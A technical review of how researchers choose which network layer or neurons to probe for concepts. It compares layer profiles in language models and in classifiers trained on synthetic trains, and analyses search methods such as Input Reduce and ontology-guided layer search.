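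Researchers have traditionally used the last layer of language models. *Layer by Layer* (2025) attributes this to a belief that earlier layers capture only low-level cues, and finds that intermediate layers often do better on a wide range of tasks. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, describe using a fixed token or layer as the usual practice, and propose a classifier that selects from all tokens and layers.

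A fixed layer near the middle is now a common alternative, and for some concepts it can perform nearly as well as the best layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) used layer 14 in a LLaMA model and layer 21 in a Gemma model, then checked ten depths. The chosen layer's ROC AUC was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every model and concept, and scores varied little from three-eighths of the depth onward. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, the middle layer beat the last in four of six models, and the two differed by at most 0.028. However, the concepts in the first study included truthfulness and sentiment, which are properties of a whole statement. A middle layer may suit them better than it suits small visual details.

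The most careful common practice is to test every layer and keep the one with the best score. But the best of many noisy scores is usually higher than that layer's true accuracy. Suppose 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 90% and the test has 100 examples, so the standard error is again 3 points. If the errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would average about 96%. In practice the errors are correlated because all the layers are tested on the same examples, so the inflation is smaller. The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another.

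*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers using only training data. It divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. It then picks the earliest layer with the highest average ROC AUC. To save time, it makes the comparison with a difference-of-averages probe, which needs no step-by-step training. It notes that two earlier studies chose their layers with logistic regression, one of them by accuracy instead of ROC AUC. The choice of probe and metric can change which layer is picked when several have similar scores.

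They are often close. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found a broad plateau in the upper-middle layers of its model, with a peak at layer 23. It used layers 23 and 24 together, although the difference between the pair and layer 23 alone was within its error margins. On such a plateau, the choice of layer hardly affects the score, and the top score doesn't show that the model stores the concept in that layer.

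Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, complains that the choice of layer is "often ad hoc". According to Henry, many studies use the final layer, a fixed depth in the middle or later part of the model, or the layer where a score for the separation between positive and negative examples peaks. Others test a range of layers and report the best. Henry is an independent researcher and the work is a preprint, but the studies above vary enough in how they choose layers to support the complaint. The criticism is fairer for studies that use a default layer without checking it than for those that compare layers using separate test data, since the comparison at least measures how much the choice affects the results.

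Researchers have proposed more systematic methods, but none has become standard. Some methods, like Ponomarev and Agafonov's, search through input sets by training mapping networks in a carefully chosen order. Others score each layer. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, base the score on how informative and regular a layer's activations are with respect to the concept. Among the 2026 studies of language models above, some fix a layer and some sweep the layers or search combinations of them, while Meyoyan and Del Corro, and separately Henry, propose new selection methods.

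## How the choice of layer changes a detector's accuracy

The same kind of probe, trained on the same labelled examples, can be almost perfect at one layer and no better than guessing at another. A concept's layer profile is a plot of its detection score against layer depth. Most profiles climb through the early layers, and many fall again before the output. The fall fits the data processing inequality, by which a later layer in a chain never carries more information about a concept than an earlier one, but the inequality does not explain the climb.

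### Why accuracy can rise while information falls

Let C be the concept label, Y the activations of one layer, and Z those of the next. A standard rule of information theory splits what the two layers together reveal about C in two ways:

I(C; Y) + I(C; Z | Y) = I(C; Z) + I(C; Y | Z)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(C; Z | Y) is what Z adds for someone who already knows Y. If the network computes Z from Y alone, Z adds nothing, and

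I(C; Z) = I(C; Y) − I(C; Y | Z)

The last term is never negative, so information about the concept either stays the same from one layer to the next or falls by the amount missing from Z.

A probe's accuracy can also fall from one layer to the next. Suppose activation a is 1 if a train has a passenger car and 0 if not, b does the same for freight wagons, and all four combinations are equally common. The next layer computes ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). Trains with only one kind of wagon give the same pair of numbers as before, but trains with both now give 0 and 0, just like trains with neither, so a probe on this layer can't distinguish those two groups.

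For the concept "exactly one of the two kinds", the best linear probe gets 75% of trains right from a and b, and all of them from the next layer, where it only has to add the two numbers. Its accuracy improves even though both layers determine the concept completely. For the concept "has a passenger car", accuracy falls from 100% to 75% at the next layer. No probe can do better there, because that layer doesn't separate trains with both kinds from trains with neither.

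Real networks discard a lot of detail. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* used a linear decoder to reconstruct each convolutional layer's input from its output in nine image classifiers, and scored each layer by the share of the input's variance recovered. In seven of the nine networks, the first layer whose filters cover more than one grid position scored nearly 1, but the last such layer scored only 0.1 to 0.4. The decline wasn't always smooth. Four similar layers in ResNet-50, with the same numbers of inputs and outputs, scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38.

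These scores don't measure how much information a network has lost about any one concept. They give most weight to whatever varies most in the layer's input, and a small empty wagon may account for very little of that variation. They are also lower bounds, since more flexible decoders recovered more from layers with a real bottleneck. V-information is the information that a limited set of decoders can recover. Unlike mutual information, it can rise with depth, because a layer may perform some of the computation that a decoder would otherwise have to do.

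Mutual information is hard to estimate in large networks. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier study of the image classifier VGG16 found that the inequality held for all but one layer. That exception must be an estimation error, because the inequality is a theorem for networks like VGG16, where each layer takes its input only from the layer before it.

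The inequality applies only to complete layers in a chain, and many input sets don't meet that condition. In a network with skip connections, the activations inside a block don't include what the skip connection carries past them, so a concept can be missing from those activations and reappear when the skip connection is added back. The same is true of a transformer's attention and feed-forward updates.

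One token's vector is also only part of a layer's state. Attention can bring in information from other tokens, so the last token's vector may carry more about a concept in layer 15 than in layer 1. The inequality applies only to all of a layer's token vectors taken together, not to a single token's vector, channel averages or a handful of selected neurons.

### Layer profiles on the trains

Ponomarev and Agafonov measured layer profiles for nine main networks. For each of the three train types, they trained a custom convolutional network with seven layers, a ResNet-18, and a MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier. All nine reached a ROC AUC of about 0.99 on 100,000 test images, so poor main network performance doesn't explain any of the differences between layers. They then trained mapping networks on one layer at a time, for every concept in the definition of the main network's train type.

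Mapping networks detected the concepts at least as well on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 as on the seven-layer network. Ponomarev and Agafonov suggest that deeper networks form a richer set of intermediate abstractions, some of which happen to match the ontology. A simpler possibility is that a sweep over more layers is more likely to include a good one.

The profiles were roughly single-peaked, and the peak's position depended on how close the concept was to the network's output in the ontology. The ten layers tested in the ResNet-18 for TypeA were the outputs of the eight residual blocks and the fully connected layers at the end. WarTrain and EmptyTrain, either of which is enough to make a train TypeA, peaked at layer 20, just before the final layer. The score for EmptyWagon improved up to layer 14, the output of the sixth block, and then declined.

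Ponomarev and Agafonov attribute the decline to the network's task. The network uses information about empty wagons to identify an EmptyTrain. Once a layer represents EmptyTrain, later layers can work out TypeA without separate information about empty wagons, so that information starts to disappear. In the two-neuron example, forming one concept also erased part of another.

The explanation is plausible. If it is right, the score shouldn't fall all the way to 0.5. Every EmptyTrain has an empty wagon, so a layer that represents only EmptyTrain still contains some information about EmptyWagon. Suppose a fifth of the trains with an empty wagon have only empty wagons. A detector that responds only to EmptyTrain ranks that fifth above every train without an empty wagon and gives the other four fifths the same score as those trains. Its ROC AUC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

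Layers also differ in how many inputs they give the detector, which complicates comparing them. If the pictures entered ResNet-18 at their original 152 × 152 pixels, the first block outputs 92,416 activations, the sixth 25,600 and the last 12,800. Part of the climb toward layer 14 could therefore come from having fewer surplus inputs rather than from the concept becoming easier to read. Having fewer inputs can't explain the later decline, because the number of inputs is still shrinking while the score falls.

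The decline also doesn't prove that the later layers lose information about EmptyWagon. They could carry as much as layer 14, but in a form that a small mapping network can't extract. They can't carry more, because these activations are taken after each skip connection's addition, so each layer's activations are computed entirely from the previous layer's.

The profiles are only roughly single-peaked because they have small dips, which Ponomarev and Agafonov had to allow for in the faster search they built on this shape. They show detailed results only for TypeA, though they report very similar patterns for the other two types. All nine networks learned from computer-generated trains with one simple ontology, which is a narrow basis for a general rule about where concepts peak.

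### Layer profiles in language models

Layers are easier to compare in a transformer because the residual stream has the same number of entries throughout. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) made an early large comparison in *Exploring Concept Depth*, training a linear probe on every layer of nine language models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families. The models had 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The probes answered yes-or-no questions from nine datasets, with a fifth of each kept for testing.

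The ROC AUC scores for Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, show how much profiles can differ within one model:

| Dataset and question | First layer | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities: is this city in this country? | 0.444 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| IMDb: is this film review positive? | 0.811 | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.984 |
| HateEval: is this post hate speech? | 0.817 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
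| Sarcasm: is this headline sarcastic? | 0.793 | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.932 |
| Counterfact: is this statement true? | 0.506 | 0.773 | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.808 |
| StrategyQA: yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 0.565 | 0.653 | 0.716 | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.666 |
| Coinflip: is the coin still heads up after these flips? | 0.712 | 0.654 | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.818 | 0.602 |

Always using the last layer would lose nothing on film reviews or hate speech, but would lose about 0.10 on Counterfact, 0.14 on StrategyQA and 0.32 on Coinflip. For Cities, almost any layer works except the very early ones. The Coinflip scores are the least certain because that dataset has only 500 examples, but a gap of 0.32 is too large to be noise. *Layer by Layer* reached a similar conclusion about the value of intermediate layers from a wide range of other tasks.

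A probe on the first layer (first column) already scores above 0.8 for film reviews and hate speech, probably because single words such as insults or praise are strong clues to the label. The Cities probe scores at chance on the first layer because no single word shows whether Lodz is in the Dominican Republic. It improves only after the model has had a few layers to connect the city with its country.

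Jin and colleagues conclude that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. This is partly circular, because they classed a dataset as easy if probes did well on it at shallow or middle depth. They also ranked the datasets independently, by how often three chat models answered the questions correctly, and found a significant correlation with the probe results. But the match is loose, since the chat models did worse on two datasets classed as easy, CommonClaim (general-knowledge statements, 65% right) and Sarcasm (66%), than on two classed as complex, StrategyQA (70%) and Counterfact (71%).

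The best depth for detecting a concept in one model doesn't reliably predict the best depth in another. A quarter of the way through the layers, the score on Counterfact was 0.524 in the smallest Qwen model, 0.754 in LLaMA-7B and 0.859 in LLaMA-13B. Small changes to the input can also change how accuracy varies with depth. When Jin and colleagues put a meaningless string such as "aaa" in front of each text, the probes for Gemma-2B reached their full accuracy at deeper layers. Storing the model's weights in 8 bits each had a similar effect, while using 16 bits made little difference.

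Most of these profiles have one main peak or a plateau, but Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, also reports profiles with several peaks. This single-author preprint covers 35 language models and seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility. Henry divides each model's depth into regions around the peaks of a separation curve and finds an average of 2.20 regions per concept in each model. For instance, temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12 in Pythia-1.4B, and credibility peaks at layers 9 and 45 in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers.

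The directions that separate positive from negative examples of a concept differ between its shallow and deep peaks. Henry compared them using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 34 cases with more than one peak, the average cosine for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41. A probe trained at one peak would therefore probably do badly at the other. Henry suspects that shallow peaks reflect telltale words and deep ones reflect meaning in context, but a direct test found no difference between the peaks.

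Some caution is needed before setting these curves beside probe scores, because Henry doesn't measure accuracy. The separation at layer ℓ is

S(ℓ) = distance between the two class averages / √(average total variance within a class)

where the total variance adds up the spread of all entries of the residual stream. A probe can ignore entries that don't help it, but S can't. Suppose the two class averages are 2 apart and the spread along the line between them is 1, so that the best cut-off along that line gives 84% accuracy. If the total variance grows from 4 to 100 because of unrelated entries, S falls from 1 to 0.2, while accuracy along that line stays at 84%. A dip between two peaks may thus have nothing to do with how well a probe would perform.

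The number of peaks also depends on how large a bump must be to count as a peak. Henry's standard setting accepts bumps as small as 0.5% of the curve's maximum, which gives ten regions for the seven concepts in GPT-2-XL. Raising the threshold to 10% gives seven, one per concept. The apparent conflict with the single-peaked profiles on the trains is partly due to a difference in how closely the curves were examined.

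Henry acknowledges that the number of regions per concept fell from 3.4 in the preprint's first version to 2.20 in the second, and that none of the seven predictions made in advance held up in the second version. One prediction was that concepts would peak in roughly the same order in every model, but the agreement between models was only 0.05, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to 0.43 when Henry defined a concept's main peak as the tallest one instead of the one with the highest overall score.

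A single language model had written all the example texts for the seven concepts. When another check used texts from a wider group of models, the depth of a concept's peak moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points, about three layers in a 32-layer model. The best layer for one set of examples may therefore not be the best for new data.

### Finding out why a detector is weak

A low score has at least four possible causes. The main network may never have learned the concept. It may have learned the concept, but the chosen layer doesn't encode it. The layer may encode the concept in a form that the probe can't read. Or the form may be readable, but the probe receives too many other inputs to pick it out. Changing the layer helps with only some of these, so it's useful to test for each.

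**The network never learned the concept.** Training gives a network no reason to represent a concept that doesn't help with its task. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested this idea using their own definition of relevance. They call a concept relevant if adding it to some set of facts makes the network's output follow from the ontology when it didn't before, without creating a contradiction. Each fact can state only whether something belongs to a single concept.

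These restrictions keep the definition from becoming trivial. If contradictions were allowed, even an open roof would be relevant to TypeA, because someone could start from the fact that a train has no open-roofed wagon, add that it has one, and derive anything from the contradiction. Limiting the facts to simple ones rules out getting the same result from "this train has no open roof or is TypeA". The definition covers only a concept's presence, but de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also count freight wagons as relevant to the TypeA network. There, the absence of freight wagons helps, since a train with one can't be an EmptyTrain.

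Mapping networks for 11 concepts were trained on each of the three main networks. Concepts relevant to a network's classification task typically had the highest accuracy, and the others the lowest. For the four best relevant concepts in each network, accuracy ranged from 93.7% to 99.5%. Differences in architecture could have affected the results, but they can't account for the whole pattern. Double-walled wagons were easier to detect in the TypeA network and RuralTrain in the TypeC network, in line with what each had to classify. If one architecture were easier to probe, it should have had higher accuracy for both concepts.

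There were two kinds of exception. LongTrain isn't relevant to TypeC, but the TypeC network had learned it anyway, because most TypeC trains in the pictures are long. Long wagons are relevant to TypeB, but were harder to detect in the TypeB network than other relevant concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite argue that the network doesn't need them once it has LongTrain and PassengerTrain. A relevant concept could therefore help a network with its task, but the network may rely on something else.

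The result for long wagons is also limited because the mapping networks received activations only from the dense part of each main network. The TypeB network may have represented long wagons in its convolutional layers and then lost that information, as ResNet-18 seems to have done with empty wagons. To conclude that a network never learned a concept, a builder has to probe every layer and find the concept readable in none. The builder also needs a control, such as an ordinary image classifier trained on the same labels. If the control works, the pictures and labels are good enough, and the main network is the likely cause of the mapping network's failure.

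**The layer doesn't encode the concept.** The data processing inequality can sometimes rule this out. If a probe succeeds on one complete layer in a chain, every earlier complete layer must encode the concept at least as well. EmptyWagon scores well at layer 14 of ResNet-18, so layers 2 to 12 must encode it too, and their lower scores must have another cause.

Nothing similar holds for the layers after the peak. The builder can train a more flexible probe there, with more examples. If that probe succeeds, it shows that the layer still encodes the concept, but the layer may encode the concept even if the probe fails, because a better probe might have worked.

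If labels are too scarce for this test, the builder can run the layer-14 detector on thousands of unlabelled pictures and train a large probe on layer 20 to reproduce the detector's outputs. If the large probe still fails, layer 20 has probably lost the information. In a language model, it's also worth trying other tokens before giving up on a layer, since the concept may be present at a token the probe didn't receive.

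Making the probe more flexible while keeping the inputs and examples the same tests whether the original probe was too simple to extract the concept. If the larger probe does clearly better on new examples, the layer encodes more about the concept than the smaller one could extract. On the trains data, the 10-5-1 network was the better of the two designs, and EmptyWagon was one of the harder concepts to extract but could still be detected in some configurations.

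*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* describes a disagreement over how flexible a probe should be. Some researchers want the simplest probe possible, so that a good score reflects the layer and not the probe's own computation. Others want the most powerful one available, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the layer. The paper's experiment combines the two approaches by starting with the best linear decoder and adding a small non-linear network of increasing width, which shows how much each increase contributes. Wider networks often recovered more, but in 18 of 20 cases the widest decoder gave the same result as the linear one on whether a trained layer or a randomly weighted copy preserved more of its input.

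It is sensible to compare layers using the probe that will later serve as the detector, because how accuracy varies across layers depends on both the concept and the probe. With unlimited examples, a probe of unlimited flexibility would do as well on the raw pixels as on any layer, so with more flexible probes, accuracy should vary less between layers and peak earlier. The best layer for a probe made of a single neuron may not be the best for a mapping network with hidden layers.

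**Other inputs obscure the concept.** A probe with too many inputs is much more accurate on the training examples than on new ones, and the gap shrinks as the builder adds labeled examples. A more flexible probe usually makes the problem worse, which helps to distinguish it from cases where the probe can't read the concept. The most direct test is to remove some inputs and see whether accuracy on new examples rises.

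De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite report that, for RuralTrain in the TypeC network, cutting 10,608 activations down to seven raised accuracy from 98.2% to 99.2%, which removed about half of the errors. For EmptyTrain in the TypeA network, two activations did as well as all 10,480, so the other inputs made little difference. Detection of freight wagons in the TypeA network was the least accurate of the twelve cases, at 93.7%, and accuracy fell to 92.6% with 453 activations. Surplus inputs don't seem to be the main problem there, so the next things to try are another layer and a more flexible probe.

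## Finding the best activations by training many mapping networks

The most direct way to choose an input set is to train a mapping network on each candidate, test them all on new pictures, and keep the best. Nobody can do this for every possible set, so each search tries only some. An exhaustive search tries every layer on its own. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite published Input Reduce, which searches for individual neurons, along with their mapping networks. Ponomarev and Agafonov search whole layers, but use the ontology to skip some.

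### Exhaustive search

For each concept, an exhaustive search trains a mapping network on every layer of the main network and picks the layer whose mapping network scored highest. This repeats the layer sweep, which goes back to Alain and Bengio, once per concept, so L layers and C concepts take L × C trainings. The search needs a trained main network, a list of its layers, pictures labelled for every concept, and a design for the mapping networks.

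Agafonov and Ponomarev include this search in their software library. They say it lets the user learn how well each concept can be extracted from every layer, but takes a long time. Ponomarev and Agafonov write that training and scoring a single mapping network typically takes dozens of minutes. For the TypeA version of ResNet-18, they considered ten layers and five concepts, which would require 50 trainings, or 25 hours at half an hour each. A network with 50 layers and an ontology with 20 relevant concepts would require 1,000 trainings, or about three weeks at the same rate.

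The search often takes much less computation than that, because a linear probe on one layer of a language model can train in seconds. The training runs are also independent, so several computers can split the work. Splitting it is harder in the other two searches, because each result determines what to train next.

The search tests every layer on its list but no others. Ponomarev and Agafonov's list for ResNet-18, for example, had nothing from inside a residual block. Because the search tests each layer separately and as a whole, it can't show whether four neurons would do better than their whole layer, or whether two layers would do better together.

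When two layers have almost the same score, it helps to compare their detectors picture by picture. Suppose that in a test on 1,000 pictures, there are 30 that only the layer-14 detector gets right and 20 that only the layer-17 detector gets right. Layer 14 leads by one percentage point, but the standard error of that lead is √50/1,000, or about 0.7 points, so the lead could easily be luck. The builder might then prefer layer 17, which has half as many activations in this network.

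An exhaustive search is also useful for checking faster methods, because it shows what they missed. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used an exhaustive analysis of different networks and data sets to validate their later method for picking a layer.

### How Input Reduce works

Input Reduce starts at the output of the main network and works back toward the input to find a small set of neurons that gives the highest accuracy. It needs the main network, a mapping-network design, labelled pictures, a method for ranking inputs, and three settings. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite removed 20% of the inputs at each step, set a patience of 8, and limited the final set to the number of activations in the dense part, about 10,500.

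The best set is empty at first, and its accuracy counts as zero. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Take the next layer, beginning with the one at the output, and combine all its neurons with the best set so far.
2. Train a new mapping network on the combined set and measure its accuracy on the validation pictures.
3. If it beats the best accuracy so far, or equals it with fewer inputs, and the set is within the size limit, save the set as the new best and reset the patience counter to 8. Otherwise, lower the counter by one, and leave the layer if the counter has dropped below zero.
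4. Rank the inputs, remove the least important 20%, and go back to step 2, until no inputs remain.
5. If this layer has produced a new best set, go on to the next layer. If it hasn't, stop and return the best set.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ranked the inputs using input perturbation, which shuffles one input's values among the pictures and measures how much worse the mapping network does. If the network does much worse, it depends on that input.

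This method can recognise inputs that are useful only in combination. For the concept "exactly one of the two kinds of wagon", neither the passenger-car activation nor the freight-wagon activation predicts the concept on its own if all four combinations are equally common. But once a mapping network has learned the rule, shuffling either activation cuts the network's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

Neurons that always have the same activation cause more trouble. If the mapping network relies equally on two of them, shuffling one disturbs only half of the signal. Both then look less important than they are, and the procedure may remove them in the same step when it should have kept one. It still keeps the best set it found earlier, but it may miss a smaller or more accurate one.

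A round that starts with 10,480 inputs takes about 41 removals to reach one input, so it trains about 42 mapping networks. Most of these networks are small, so if training time were proportional to the number of inputs, the whole round would take only about five times as long as its first training (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5).

Ranking the inputs can take more computation than training the network. If the program shuffles 10,480 inputs one at a time and tests each change on the 200 validation pictures, the mapping network makes about two million predictions. Fifty passes through 800 training pictures require only 40,000 predictions, though each also requires a weight correction. Input Reduce can train dozens of networks at each layer it visits, though it may visit fewer layers than an exhaustive search. Ponomarev and Agafonov say it requires one mapping network per concept and layer, but that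 is the number for an exhaustive search.

### Where Input Reduce can go wrong

The patience setting is supposed to end unpromising rounds early. In the published pseudocode, the stopping test checks whether the fixed setting of 8, rather than the counter, has dropped below zero. The setting never changes, so a program that followed the pseudocode literally would run every round to the end. This is probably a mistake. If the test used the counter, a round would end after nine trainings in a row without a new best set.

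Nine trainings aren't many for a wide layer. By the ninth, the procedure has removed inputs eight times, and 17% (0.8⁸) of them remain. Suppose a layer adds 10,000 neurons, of which only five are useful, and the surplus inputs keep accuracy below the previous best. The search would abandon the layer with about 1,700 inputs left, long before narrowing them to the useful five.

The size limit can make this worse, because a set above the limit lowers the patience counter even though it cannot become the new best. With a limit of 10,480, a round that starts with more than about 62,000 inputs is still over the limit at its ninth training. The procedure would then reject the layer without having tried any set it was allowed to keep. Early convolutional layers can easily be this large, since 16 filters applied at every position of a 152 × 152 picture produce about 370,000 activations. A builder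 could avoid the problem by lowering the counter only for sets within the limit.

The order of the layers also matters, because the search never restores a neuron it has removed. In the example with two kinds of wagon, suppose the activation for passenger cars is in a late layer and the one for freight wagons is in an earlier layer. The passenger-car activation looks useless when the search ranks the late layer, so the search will probably have discarded it before reaching the freight-wagon activation.

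A bigger risk is that the search stops at the first layer that brings no gain, because some concepts may be unreadable in the last few layers but easy to read in an early one. The search can get past a few useless layers by chance, since the best of several accuracies near 50% is often slightly higher than the previous best, but the previous best gets harder to beat with each layer. If all the trainings were equally good and their errors independent, nine new ones would have a 1 in 2 chance of beating the best of nine earlier ones, a 1 in 3 chance against 18, and a 1 in 4 chance against 27. The search would pass all three comparisons only about 4% of the time.

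De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that the procedure offers no formal guarantees about the set it returns. The evidence for the procedure comes from their experiments on the trains.

### Twelve detectors before and after

They tested Input Reduce on the same twelve cases they used to compare mapping networks with convolutional ones. The table compares detectors that read the whole dense part (roughly 10,500 inputs) with detectors that read only the inputs the search selected.

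| Main network | Concept | Accuracy, whole dense part | Accuracy, Input Reduce | Change, in points | Inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeA | Freight wagon | 93.67% | 92.63% | −1.04 | 453 |
| TypeA | WarTrain | 97.19% | 99.30% | +2.11 | 4 |
| TypeA | EmptyTrain | 99.37% | 99.42% | +0.05 | 2 |
| TypeA | Double-walled wagon | 99.50% | 99.28% | −0.22 | 4 |
| TypeB | Freight wagon | 96.76% | 96.29% | −0.47 | 2,374 |
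| TypeB | PassengerTrain | 94.85% | 94.33% | −0.52 | 1,107 |
| TypeB | LongTrain | 96.70% | 97.01% | +0.31 | 534 |
| TypeB | FreightTrain | 95.23% | 94.93% | −0.30 | 1,247 |
| TypeC | Freight wagon | 94.59% | 95.00% | +0.41 | 519 |
| TypeC | RuralTrain | 98.20% | 99.16% | +0.96 | 7 |
| TypeC | MixedTrain | 94.84% | 97.50% | +2.66 | 14 |
| TypeC | Long wagon | 98.13% | 98.14% | +0.01 | 12 |

The detectors kept 5% of their inputs on average. Six of them kept between 2 and 14 inputs, less than 0.2%, and gained 0.9 points on average. The other six kept between 453 and 2,374 inputs, or 4% to 23%, and lost 0.3 points on average. The average change across all the detectors is positive, but it would be slightly negative without MixedTrain, WarTrain and RuralTrain.

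Each of those three concepts is one of the two alternatives in the definition of its network's target type. To recognise TypeC, for example, the main network has to work out something close to "RuralTrain or MixedTrain", so a few neurons would plausibly be enough to detect either one. This is only a tendency, since PassengerTrain has the same role in the definition of TypeB and its detector kept 1,107 inputs.

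The number of inputs kept is an unreliable measure of how widely a main network spreads a concept over its neurons. By that measure, freight wagons would be spread widely in all three networks. But Input Reduce compares sets of inputs using only 200 validation pictures, so each picture is worth half a percentage point. If a mapping network classifies 190 pictures correctly with 453 inputs and 189 with 20, the procedure keeps all 453. The standard error at that accuracy is about 1.5 points, so chance can determine whether it keeps hundreds of inputs or dozens. A builder who wants a small detector could instead take the smallest set whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best.

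This kind of luck affects which set is selected, but it doesn't inflate the accuracies in the table, because those come from separate test pictures. If the 20 repetitions were independent, test sampling alone would give each average accuracy a standard error of about 0.15 points. The changes for EmptyTrain and long wagons are therefore too small to distinguish from sampling noise, while those for WarTrain and MixedTrain are much too large to be noise.

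The large gains may have come from removing surplus inputs that caused the mapping network to overfit, or from finding better inputs elsewhere. Input Reduce can continue past the dense part into the convolutional layers, and the size limit restricts only how many activations it keeps, so some of the selected sets may include activations that the original detectors never received. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite give the number of inputs kept but not their layers, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations. Running Input Reduce on the dense part alone would test them. If MixedTrain still reached 97.5%, removing surplus inputs would be enough to explain its gain.

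The loss for freight wagons in the TypeA network could have occurred because the search never tested the whole dense part, even though the size limit allowed it. Each round adds one layer to the best set so far, which earlier rounds may already have cut down, so the search tests the full dense part only if it has kept every layer up to that point.

The finished detector can be tiny. With four inputs, a 10-5-1 mapping network has 111 parameters instead of more than 100,000. The search saves no memory, though, because it has to load all of a layer's activations before removing any.

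### Using the ontology to skip layers

Ponomarev and Agafonov's search returns one whole layer per concept, as an exhaustive search does, but trains fewer mapping networks. It relies on two patterns in their layer profiles. Each profile has roughly one peak, and that peak tends to be closer to the output for concepts closer to the target type.

The search first lists the concepts in breadth-first order, starting from the target and moving to the concepts in its definition, then the concepts in their definitions, and so on. The definition of TypeA mentions WarTrain and EmptyTrain, so these come first. The definition of WarTrain leads to double-walled wagons and passenger cars, and the definition of EmptyTrain leads to empty wagons. Each concept's parent is the one whose definition led to it, so EmptyTrain is the parent of EmptyWagon.

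The search then goes through the concepts one by one. If a concept's parent is the target itself, the search starts at the last layer. Otherwise, it starts at the layer that worked best for the parent. It then moves toward the input, training and scoring one mapping network per layer, and stops once it is more than a set number of layers, again called the patience, past the best one so far.

Ponomarev and Agafonov worked through the TypeA version of ResNet-18 with a patience of 1. The ten layers on their list have the numbers 2, 4, 7, 9, 12, 14, 17, 19, 20 and 21. Following the stopping rule with the peaks they found gives these steps:

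| Concept | Parent | Layers tried, in order | Best layer | Trainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WarTrain | TypeA | 21, 20, 19, 17 | 20 | 4 |
| EmptyTrain | TypeA | 21, 20, 19, 17 | 20 | 4 |
| EmptyWagon | EmptyTrain | 20, 19, 17, 14, 12, 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Double-walled wagon and passenger car | WarTrain | from 20 toward the input | one for each concept | 9 in total |

For EmptyWagon, the search starts at layer 20 because that was the best layer for EmptyTrain. It finds its best score at layer 14 and then tries layers 12 and 9, which are both worse. Layer 9 is two places past layer 14 on the list, which exceeds the patience, so the search stops without training on layers 7, 4 or 2.

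The search took 23 trainings instead of 50 and found the best layer for all five concepts. At half an hour per training, that is 11.5 hours instead of 25.

Only three of the 27 trainings saved came from using the ontology to start each concept at its parent's layer. The other 24 came from stopping early. If every concept had started at layer 21, the three wagon concepts would each have needed one more training, bringing the total to 26. The ontology would help more in a network where the parents peak further from the output.

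In general, the search takes d + π + 2 trainings per concept, where d is the number of places between the starting layer and the best one, and π is the patience. It takes fewer if it reaches the first layer before the patience limit stops it. Ponomarev and Agafonov say the advantage is even greater for deeper main networks, but they give no counts. With a patience of 1, the search takes six trainings at any depth if the best layer stays three places from the start, but the number grows with the network if the best layer stays at the same relative depth.

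Language models may be closer to the second case. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) reports that probe accuracy for how concrete a word is peaks in the middle layers. In a model with 32 layers, a search that starts at the output and finds its peak at layer 16 takes 19 trainings instead of 32. When each probe takes seconds, avoiding 13 trainings hardly justifies the risk of missing the best layer.

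Ponomarev and Agafonov also tried golden-section search, a standard way to find the top of a single-peaked curve. It compares two layers inside the range and discards the end of the range next to the lower-scoring layer, because the peak can't lie there. The next comparison needs only one new layer. Each comparison removes about 38% of the range, so searching 100 layers takes about 11 trainings.

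In practice, golden-section search was no more efficient than moving one layer at a time, because the peak was usually within two or three layers of the start. They also thought it was more likely to miss the highest point, because real profiles have small dips.

### When the shortcuts miss the best layer

Stopping early fails when the score stays flat near the output. Suppose the detector for a small detail has a ROC AUC of 0.50 at layers 20, 19 and 17, but 0.90 at layer 7. With a patience of 1, a search that starts at layer 20 stops after three trainings and returns a layer where the detector does no better than chance. A builder who sees the low score has a reason to try the remaining layers.

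A second peak can make a search miss the best layer without any such warning, because the score it returns still looks good. In a 12-layer network, for example, a concept might score 0.88 at layer 8, 0.80 at layer 5, 0.90 at layer 4 and 0.97 at layer 3, with no other layer above 0.88. A search from the output with a patience of 1 stops at layer 6 and returns layer 8. It would need a patience of 3 to reach layer 4. A golden-section search that starts by comparing layers 8 and 5 also misses layer 3, because layer 8 scores higher and the search then discards every layer below 5.

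Henry, in *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, describes the separation curves of language models as "frequently multimodal", meaning that they have several peaks. Probe accuracy need not have the same peaks, but if it did, the patience might have to be very large. For example, the separation curve for credibility in GPT-2-XL peaks at layers 9 and 45. If probe accuracy also peaked there and the earlier peak were higher, a search from the output could need a patience of up to 35, and stopping early would save almost nothing.

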